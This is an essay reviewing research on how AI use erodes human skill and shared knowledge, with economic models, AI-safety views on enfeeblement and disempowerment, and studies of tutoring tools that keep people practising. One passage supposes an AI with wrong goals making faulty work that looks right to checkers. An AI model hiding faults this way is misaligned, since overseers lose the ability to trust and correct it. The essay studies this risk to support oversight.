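Losing a junior job affects expertise only if people can't learn the same things elsewhere. Much of what experts know is tacit, and beginners learn it by working beside them. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) presents an economic model in which each beginner works for one expert and ends up as skilled as that expert.

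Suppose an expert with a skill of 10 needs four beginners to do her routine work, and all four will eventually reach her skill level. If AI takes over half the routine work, she needs only two. The other two go to work for an expert with a skill of 6, who previously couldn't attract anyone. More work gets done, because two experts are producing instead of one, and all four beginners still have jobs. But the next generation's average skill falls from 10 to 8, because two of the beginners now learn from the less skilled expert and reach only 6.

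In Ide's full model, this slows the spread of the best methods and can reduce economic growth. The beginners can't easily prevent it, because they have only their labour to offer and AI has made it less valuable. They would gain from paying the better expert to take them on, but they have no savings, can't borrow against skills they don't have yet, and can't accept a wage below zero.

AI could also have the opposite effect if it saves the best expert enough supervision time to take on more projects and train more people than before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on whether AI is moving beginners to worse mentors. The employment studies can't provide that evidence. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, uses data that don't cover training or later careers.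 A shortage of experts would also take time to appear, since someone a firm didn't hire at 22 might not have become a senior engineer until her thirties.

The last step, in which too few people can spot the AI's mistakes, has only indirect support so far. Shaw and Nave found that people often accept a chatbot's wrong answers, and Shen and Tamkin found that engineers who had AI learned least about diagnosing errors. Both studies looked at individuals over a single session, so neither shows that a profession has fewer competent checkers than it used to.

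### A model of knowledge collapse

Even people who never hire or train anyone may affect what others know. A programmer who solves a rare bug might post the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where thousands of others can find it. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she has nothing to post. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this side effect across a whole society in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

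In the model, people need two kinds of knowledge to make good decisions. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of the patient in front of her. Specific knowledge is worthless on its own, because a careful examination doesn't help a doctor who understands nothing about the disease. People learn both kinds through the same effort. The specific knowledge benefits them personally, but the general knowledge mostly benefits others, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work.

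AI supplies only specific knowledge, such as a recommendation for this patient. That makes each decision better, but it also gives people less reason to learn, so they add less to the general stock. Meanwhile the world keeps changing, and old general knowledge goes out of date. In simplified notation, the stock in the next period is

1 / (D + 1/(X + C))

X is the current precision of general knowledge, C is what people's learning adds to it, and D is how much the world changes. As an invented example, suppose X starts at 5 and D is 0.1.

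| | Learning adds 5 | Learning adds 2.5 | Learning adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one period | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| After five periods | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| In the long run | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0 |

If people learn half as much and continue at that rate, knowledge falls by about a fifth and then levels off. In the full model, however, specific knowledge becomes less useful as general knowledge declines, so people put in even less effort and knowledge falls further.

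Whether the decline stops depends on how sharply people respond to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this by the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the benefit of a little more effort falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, AI reduces general knowledge but some always survives. If it is above 4, there is a tipping point, and a society that falls below it loses all its general knowledge. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and above a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses whatever its starting level.

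An elasticity of 4 means that people respond very strongly. If the benefit of studying a little more fell by 10%, they would study about a third less. That may be realistic for a hobbyist looking up how to prune a tree, but it's hard to believe of medical students, who must pass exams whatever tools they will have later. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly argue that compulsory training makes collapse less likely in medicine.

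Gradual losses don't require such a strong response. In both cases, improving AI makes people better off up to a point, then worse off, because the damage to shared knowledge eventually outweighs the better advice. The accuracy that leaves people best off can be close to the level that causes complete collapse. In very large communities, it approaches 1/α of that level, where α describes how fast the burden of effort rises. Collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy would be more than 80% of the level that causes collapse.

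#### How far the model applies

The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says it implies a policy of suspending the use of such AI until public knowledge recovers, then permanently limiting its accuracy. A patient who got a worse diagnosis because of that limit could reasonably object. Sharing knowledge more widely would also help, and in the model it always makes people better off.

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. That already looks wrong in mathematics, where AI has solved major open problems. Acemoglu and colleagues also extend the model to let AI produce some general knowledge. Knowledge then falls, but not to zero, and the rest of the argument still holds as long as AI can't fully replace human learning. If it can, society's knowledge could keep growing while people understand less and less of it, which is close to what the Fields medallists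 fear.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats each generation as a batch of identical people who don't overlap with the next, and argues that including older people would change its main results. Grandparents and retired colleagues do pass on what they know, which should at least slow a decline but might not prevent it. In Ide's model, generations overlap and automation can still slow the spread of skill because of which experts the young learn from.

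Some of the model's mechanism is visible in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These studies show that people contribute less to two public stores of knowledge, but not that they know less, since a programmer may learn the same thing from a chatbot without writing it down for others. Nobody has shown that any field is near a tipping point. The tipping point also depends on the form of the equations, as does Park and colleagues' threshold for individual skill.

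### Enfeeblement in AI safety

AI safety researchers were discussing this kind of loss before ChatGPT. Russell's image of passengers on a cruise ship run by machines comes from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ship may be comfortable and going where the passengers want. Rousse reports that Russell didn't think better engineering alone could solve the problem, and hoped for a culture that values "autonomy, agency, and ability". The writer Brian Christian thinks AI could enfeeble people by spoiling them, as parents spoil a child by giving her whatever she asks for.

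Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists human enfeeblement among the ways AI could endanger humanity's survival. It separates events, such as someone releasing a powerful AI with the wrong goals, from hazardous social conditions, which include enfeeblement, unsafe races to develop AI, and the economic displacement of people. On this view, enfeeblement is dangerous partly because it makes a disaster more likely, even though it doesn't directly cause one.

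*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, classes enfeeblement as a systemic risk that builds gradually. Systemic risks come from how AI spreads through society, and they can arise even if every AI system behaves well.

### Losing ability and losing power

The passengers on Russell's ship have lost an ability, but they might still own the ship. If they dislike the route, they can order a different route or replace the machines. Someone locked in her cabin may know how to sail, but she can't control where the ship goes.

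In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and labour, for example, can't ignore them completely. If AI can do the work and generate the revenue, economies and governments have less reason to serve people, who could gradually lose influence even if they kept all their skills and no AI seized control.

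Handing over decisions to AI doesn't have to lead to permanent disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way of regaining it. People who delegate widely may still keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

Those safeguards depend partly on ability. A town council that has an AI prepare its budget can still legally reject the budget, but if no councillor understands it, they won't know when they should. They could appoint a second AI to advise them, but they would have no better way of judging its advice. If they decided to take the work back, they would first have to find someone who could do it. So a loss of ability can leave people with legal power they can't use well, and it can make lost power harder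 to recover.

### Deskilling and the risk of extinction

Eisikovits wanted people to worry less about an AI apocalypse and more about their own declining judgement. His advice makes sense if an apocalypse is far-fetched and attention to one worry takes attention from the other. But progress in AI has weakened his reasons for dismissing catastrophe, and a government can respond to both worries at once by paying to train people to inspect AI systems.

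Others could reply that a loss of skill hardly matters beside extinction. The main reason, given by Grey and Segerie, is that humanity can't learn from a mistake that ends it. A country whose engineers have forgotten how to design bridges still has its textbooks and could train new engineers, at a cost. People who think AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone in the next few years can reasonably put preventing extinction first. The reply is less persuasive to someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely and widespread deskilling is almost certain. It also assumes that people could recover the lost skills, which is doubtful for tacit knowledge once the last experts have retired.

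The two dangers are connected if people need judgement to keep AI under control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap":

G = C_AI − C_control

C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that have serious consequences, and C_control for society's capacity to understand, monitor and stop AI systems. They stress that nobody has a common scale for measuring the two, so the equation only helps organise the question. It does show that the gap, G, can widen either because AI becomes more capable or because society becomes less able to control it. If AI stopped improving but inspectors, managers and officials kept losing the ability to assess it, G would still grow.

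Deskilling could contribute to a catastrophe without superintelligence by widening the gap between what AI does and what people can check. Critch and Krueger also hold that AI could threaten humanity's survival without reaching human-level intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki add that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if they are widely used or connected to important decisions. However, a wider gap isn't necessarily dangerous, because existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be. Deskilling also adds less to the risk if AI is controlled by a few specialists who keep their skills while everyone else loses theirs.

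### Whether stronger AI still needs human checkers

If AI becomes much better than people at a task, human checkers may do more harm than good. For example, a lawyer checking 10,000 contracts written by AI might correct 60% of the faulty ones but introduce a fault into 1% of the sound ones.

| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty contracts before checking | 500 | 10 |
| Faulty contracts she corrects | 300 | 6 |
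| Sound contracts she spoils | 95 | 100 |
| Faulty contracts after checking | 295 | 104 |

She removes about two fifths of the faults when she works with the weaker AI, but makes the contracts ten times worse when she works with the stronger one. She would probably also correct fewer than 60% of the stronger AI's faults, because they would be subtler and she would rarely see one. Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two alone, although most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's.

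The example assumes that all faults are equally bad. If one of the stronger AI's ten faults would bankrupt a client and the lawyer's own faults are misplaced commas, the check may still be worthwhile. The example also assumes that the AI's faults are honest mistakes. An AI with the wrong goals might produce faulty work that looks right to whoever checks it, and its record on ordinary contracts would then be little evidence of how it would handle an important one. A more capable AI would be better at hiding such faults, so checking would become both more valuable and more difficult.

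Other machines can do much of the checking. A computer can confirm that every step of a mathematical proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one people wanted to prove. Using one AI to check another is harder, because two systems that learned from similar data may make the same mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of such shared failures when important institutions rely on the same models.

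Stronger AI probably makes routine human checking pointless in many jobs, while making it more important that some people can examine the AI's goals and investigate rare, serious failures. A society may need only a few thousand such people, but they need more skill than routine checkers do. In the past, professions found their best experts among the many beginners who had spent years on ordinary cases. If AI handles those cases, someone will have to pay for that practice as training, because the work will no longer pay for it.

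## Ways of using AI that keep people in practice

When AI handles the ordinary cases that used to train beginners, people need another way to practice. Designers can build tools that leave part of the work to the user, schools and employers can have people do some tasks without AI, and people can set their own rules for using it. Any of these might turn AI use that replaces people's abilities into use that expands them, but researchers have rarely tested this by taking the AI away afterwards.

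### An attempt before the answer

Bastani's guided tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, avoided the lower exam scores seen with the open chatbot. A stricter tool makes people commit to their own answer before it replies. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, an interruption that pushes people to think a problem through instead of accepting the first answer they see. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and rules such as naming an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

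In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think about an AI's recommendations rather than simply accept them. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explaining its recommendations did. But people tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

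Explanations may help less because reading them carefully also takes effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which all three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, forcing helps least the people who are probably quickest to accept an answer.

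These experiments measured decisions people made with the AI, not what they could do later without it. There is still reason to expect that attempting an answer helps people keep their abilities, because a real attempt is practice. Someone who unlocks the answer by typing "don't know" gets no practice. The tool must also withhold answers reliably. One lecturer in the trial by Li and colleagues rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, but it still gave away answers to discussion questions.

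Charging for help may also encourage people to try first. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive, though the difference could be due to chance.

An AI assistant can also withhold too much help. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each of 132 students in a beginners' programming course one of four AI assistants. None would write a complete solution. Two gave short, direct explanations, and two only asked guiding questions. One of each kind could see the problem and the student's code.

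Students rated the questioning assistant that could see their code 3.5 out of 5 for helping them finish, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others. They may have been irritated that it kept asking them about a bug it could see. There was no sign that the questions helped them understand the bug better, since its users were the least likely to explain the bug fully afterwards, although that difference could be due to chance.

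### Study modes

OpenAI's study mode and Google's Guided Learning are versions of the companies' chatbots that guide students with questions and hints.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with over 300 college students. Some could use ChatGPT's study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes before exams in microeconomics and neuroscience. The others studied with ordinary online resources, such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into some students' study time. Nobody used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that study mode teaches more than ordinary ChatGPT does.

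Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 maths classes used Guided Learning in half of their lessons for eight weeks. On tests that an outside firm designed and ran, these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than classes with standard lessons (margin of error 0.03 to 0.49). Pupils who were already good at maths gained most.

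The trial didn't include an ordinary chatbot either. The pupils worked in pairs on questions their teacher had prepared, and the teacher then led a discussion, which is very different from working alone to a deadline. Pupils mainly sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations. By contrast, most of the people Liu and colleagues asked, who had worked unsupervised, said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers.

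There is much less independent evidence on study modes. For Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a college writing teacher tried OpenAI's version. It identified a deliberate mistake in scientific notation and explained how to correct it. It replied that it would not write the teacher's essay, but after criticising a weak opening paragraph, it supplied a rewritten one. Lira's experiments with cover letters suggest that a student could learn from comparing the two paragraphs, but the student could also just paste in the new one.

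### Scheduled practice without AI

The Polish colonoscopy researchers recommended training to preserve doctors' detection skills, according to *AI use in colonoscopy may reduce clinician skills*, from Becker's ASC. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has since published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and Sinonquel. It recommends training in three stages: prerequisites for doctors to meet before adopting AI, core training in its use, and requirements for maintaining competence afterwards. The curriculum is based on a formal expert consensus process, which is weaker support than a trial of the training would be.

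Hospitals could also schedule days without AI. In the small model of practice and forgetting, an expert who keeps doing half her tasks unaided loses little skill. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided practice did not prevent it, though the fall might have been larger without the practice. The detection rate did not fall at the Japanese hospital that used AI in only half of its endoscopy rooms. If doctors' main problem is inattention, a hospital might get more from AI-free days by telling each doctor how many adenomas she found on those days.

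Airlines have long dealt with automation eroding pilots' skills. In a 2013 safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to promote manual flying when appropriate. In Casner's simulator tests, pilots navigated much worse than they steered, which suggests that turning off the autopilot isn't enough. Pilots could practise the more fragile skill by navigating without the flight computer, preferably in a simulator, where a mistake does no harm.

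Schools can require unaided exams, which give students a reason to learn the material even if a chatbot could do their homework. But the students in Bastani's study knew they would face such an exam, and those with the open chatbot still learned less without noticing. With a short unaided quiz every week, students would find out sooner that they were falling behind, and recalling the material would be useful practice.

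In January 2026 England's Department for Education added a section on cognitive development to *Generative AI*, its safety standards for AI products in schools. The law firm Stone King, in *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards*, describes the section as a response to the risk of "cognitive offload". In the *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister said AI must "encourage, not spoon feed" and should help pupils "tease out the answer". The standards are for companies that supply schools and colleges, so they have little effect on a pupil who uses an ordinary chatbot on her own phone.

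### Rules for deciding what to delegate

An experiment in Chile provides good evidence that advice to individuals can work. For the study, *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a chatbot to accompany a university econometrics course. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails encouraging them to use it. More of these students used the chatbot, but their scores didn't improve.

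Before the final exam, half the students, chosen by a new random draw, received three emails with advice on using the chatbot. The advice was to have it tutor them step by step, set practice questions and give feedback, and to check its answers. These students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the others and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. They did better on questions that required written reasoning but not on multiple-choice questions.

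Every student could use the chatbot, so access to it can't explain the difference. This is firmer evidence than Liu's results on hint-seekers, who chose for themselves how to use AI. But the study covered only 289 students in one course, and the emails may also have reminded them to revise.

Tsim and Gutoreva (2026) propose a more elaborate rule in *SCAN*. Before starting a task, a person asks what she could do alone, what she could do with help, and what the AI can do. She then puts the task, or each part of it, into one of four categories.

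| Category | When it applies | What SCAN recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | She couldn't do the task even with expert help, but AI can | Limit this use, and add checks because she can't judge the result |
| Complement | She could do the task and check the result herself | Delegate if useful, but set the aims and check the work |
| Aid | She knows something about the task, but not enough | Ask for hints or examples and do the thinking herself |
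| Non-negotiable | The task needs a human mentor, or human judgement and accountability | Work with a more experienced person |

Someone who can draw a chart but has never built an interactive dashboard would put the dashboard under Aid. She might ask the AI which functions she needs, then write the program herself. Tsim and Gutoreva also recommend "explain-back" practice, in which people reconstruct the AI's reasoning and produce a small solution of their own. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) applies SCAN to medical training. It cites a junior doctor whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it, a problem that explain-back would expose.

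SCAN is still a proposal. Neither paper reports a trial comparing people who use it with people who don't, although the medical paper makes testable predictions. SCAN also requires beginners to judge their own knowledge, which is difficult. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students examining virtual patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. Tsim and Gutoreva acknowledge this problem and suggest that teachers supervise the sorting.

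An expert who keeps delegating tasks she could do herself may lose the skill, as Tsim and Gutoreva acknowledge. Yet they measure expertise by the share of tasks a person puts under Complement. If she moves four of 20 tasks from Aid to Complement, her score could rise from 25% to 45% without any improvement in her ability. Doing one of these tasks without AI every few weeks would be a better test of her skill.

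### Preferences, switching and time

People don't always prefer the help that teaches them most. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), instructors tried a chatbot that asked questions and one that gave long explanations. They more often said that the questioning chatbot had taught them something, but only 39% gave the same answer when asked which chatbot they preferred and which taught them more.

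A student who dislikes a tool can also use another one. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiment, 23% of the students with the least popular assistant also used an outside chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, though this difference could be due to chance. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, analysed 9,490 tutoring chats and found that students in real courses often ignored a chatbot's guiding questions. In one chat, the tutor kept offering hints until the student demanded the answer, then gave it. A company whose chatbot refused to give answers might lose customers to a rival, even if many of them would learn more by staying.

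Attempting a question before asking AI also takes time. A worker who asks AI 20 questions a day and tries each one for three minutes first will spend an hour a day on these attempts. If she does this only for the four questions that involve a skill she wants to keep, she will spend 12 minutes.

### Training AI for people's long-term ability

Liu and colleagues call measures such as limits on use and chatbots that ask questions "band-aids", because people will always be tempted to delegate to an AI that does almost anything immediately. They want developers to train AI to support what people can do without it as well as with it, just as a good mentor knows when not to help. They haven't built or tested such a system.

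Developers could measure whether an AI meets this aim by randomly giving people different versions of it for several months, then testing everyone without it. They couldn't rely on user ratings instead, because in Li and colleagues' trial, exam scores rose but students' satisfaction with their courses didn't detectably change. Performance with the AI is also a poor substitute for testing people without it. When Wu and colleagues used that performance to predict how well people would later solve puzzles alone, they overestimated the people who had asked for help.

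Testing what people can do without AI is slow, so developers will want earlier signs of progress. OpenAI is developing measures that include persistence, motivation, recall, and how well students plan and monitor their own studying. Researchers are trying these measures with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure after mixed results for its product. Exam scores don't measure persistence, but an AI trained to increase persistence might learn to be less helpful, making people struggle for longer. Outside researchers would still need to test what people could do alone.

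Even with perfect measurements, someone has to decide how much unaided ability matters. Suppose that after using one AI translator, Ana scores 85 with it and 45 without it. After using another, which makes her try each sentence first, she scores 75 with it and 65 without it. If a developer adds w times her unaided score to her aided score, the first translator gets 85 + 45w and the second gets 75 + 65w. The second scores higher only if w is above 0.5.

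Ana might want a low w for business letters and a high one for talking to her husband's grandmother. A company that chose w for her would be deciding where she should put her effort. This is paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. It could be harmful if she needed a translation quickly in a hospital, or if a man with dyslexia had to practise spelling before he could write to his doctor. Neagu and colleagues similarly argue that students who skip a tutor's questions aren't necessarily harming themselves, because their learning goals may differ from those the tutor assumes.

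Users could choose when an AI makes them try a task before it helps, but if they could change the setting whenever they were tired, they would again face the temptation that worries Liu and colleagues. Someone could instead tell her AI in advance to make her try first when she is practicing Spanish but not when she is filling out tax forms, and to wait a day before accepting any change to that rule. An adult who sets such a rule is limiting herself, which is much easier to defend than a company limiting her. Children are less able to judge what they will need later, so there is a stronger case for letting parents and teachers choose for them.
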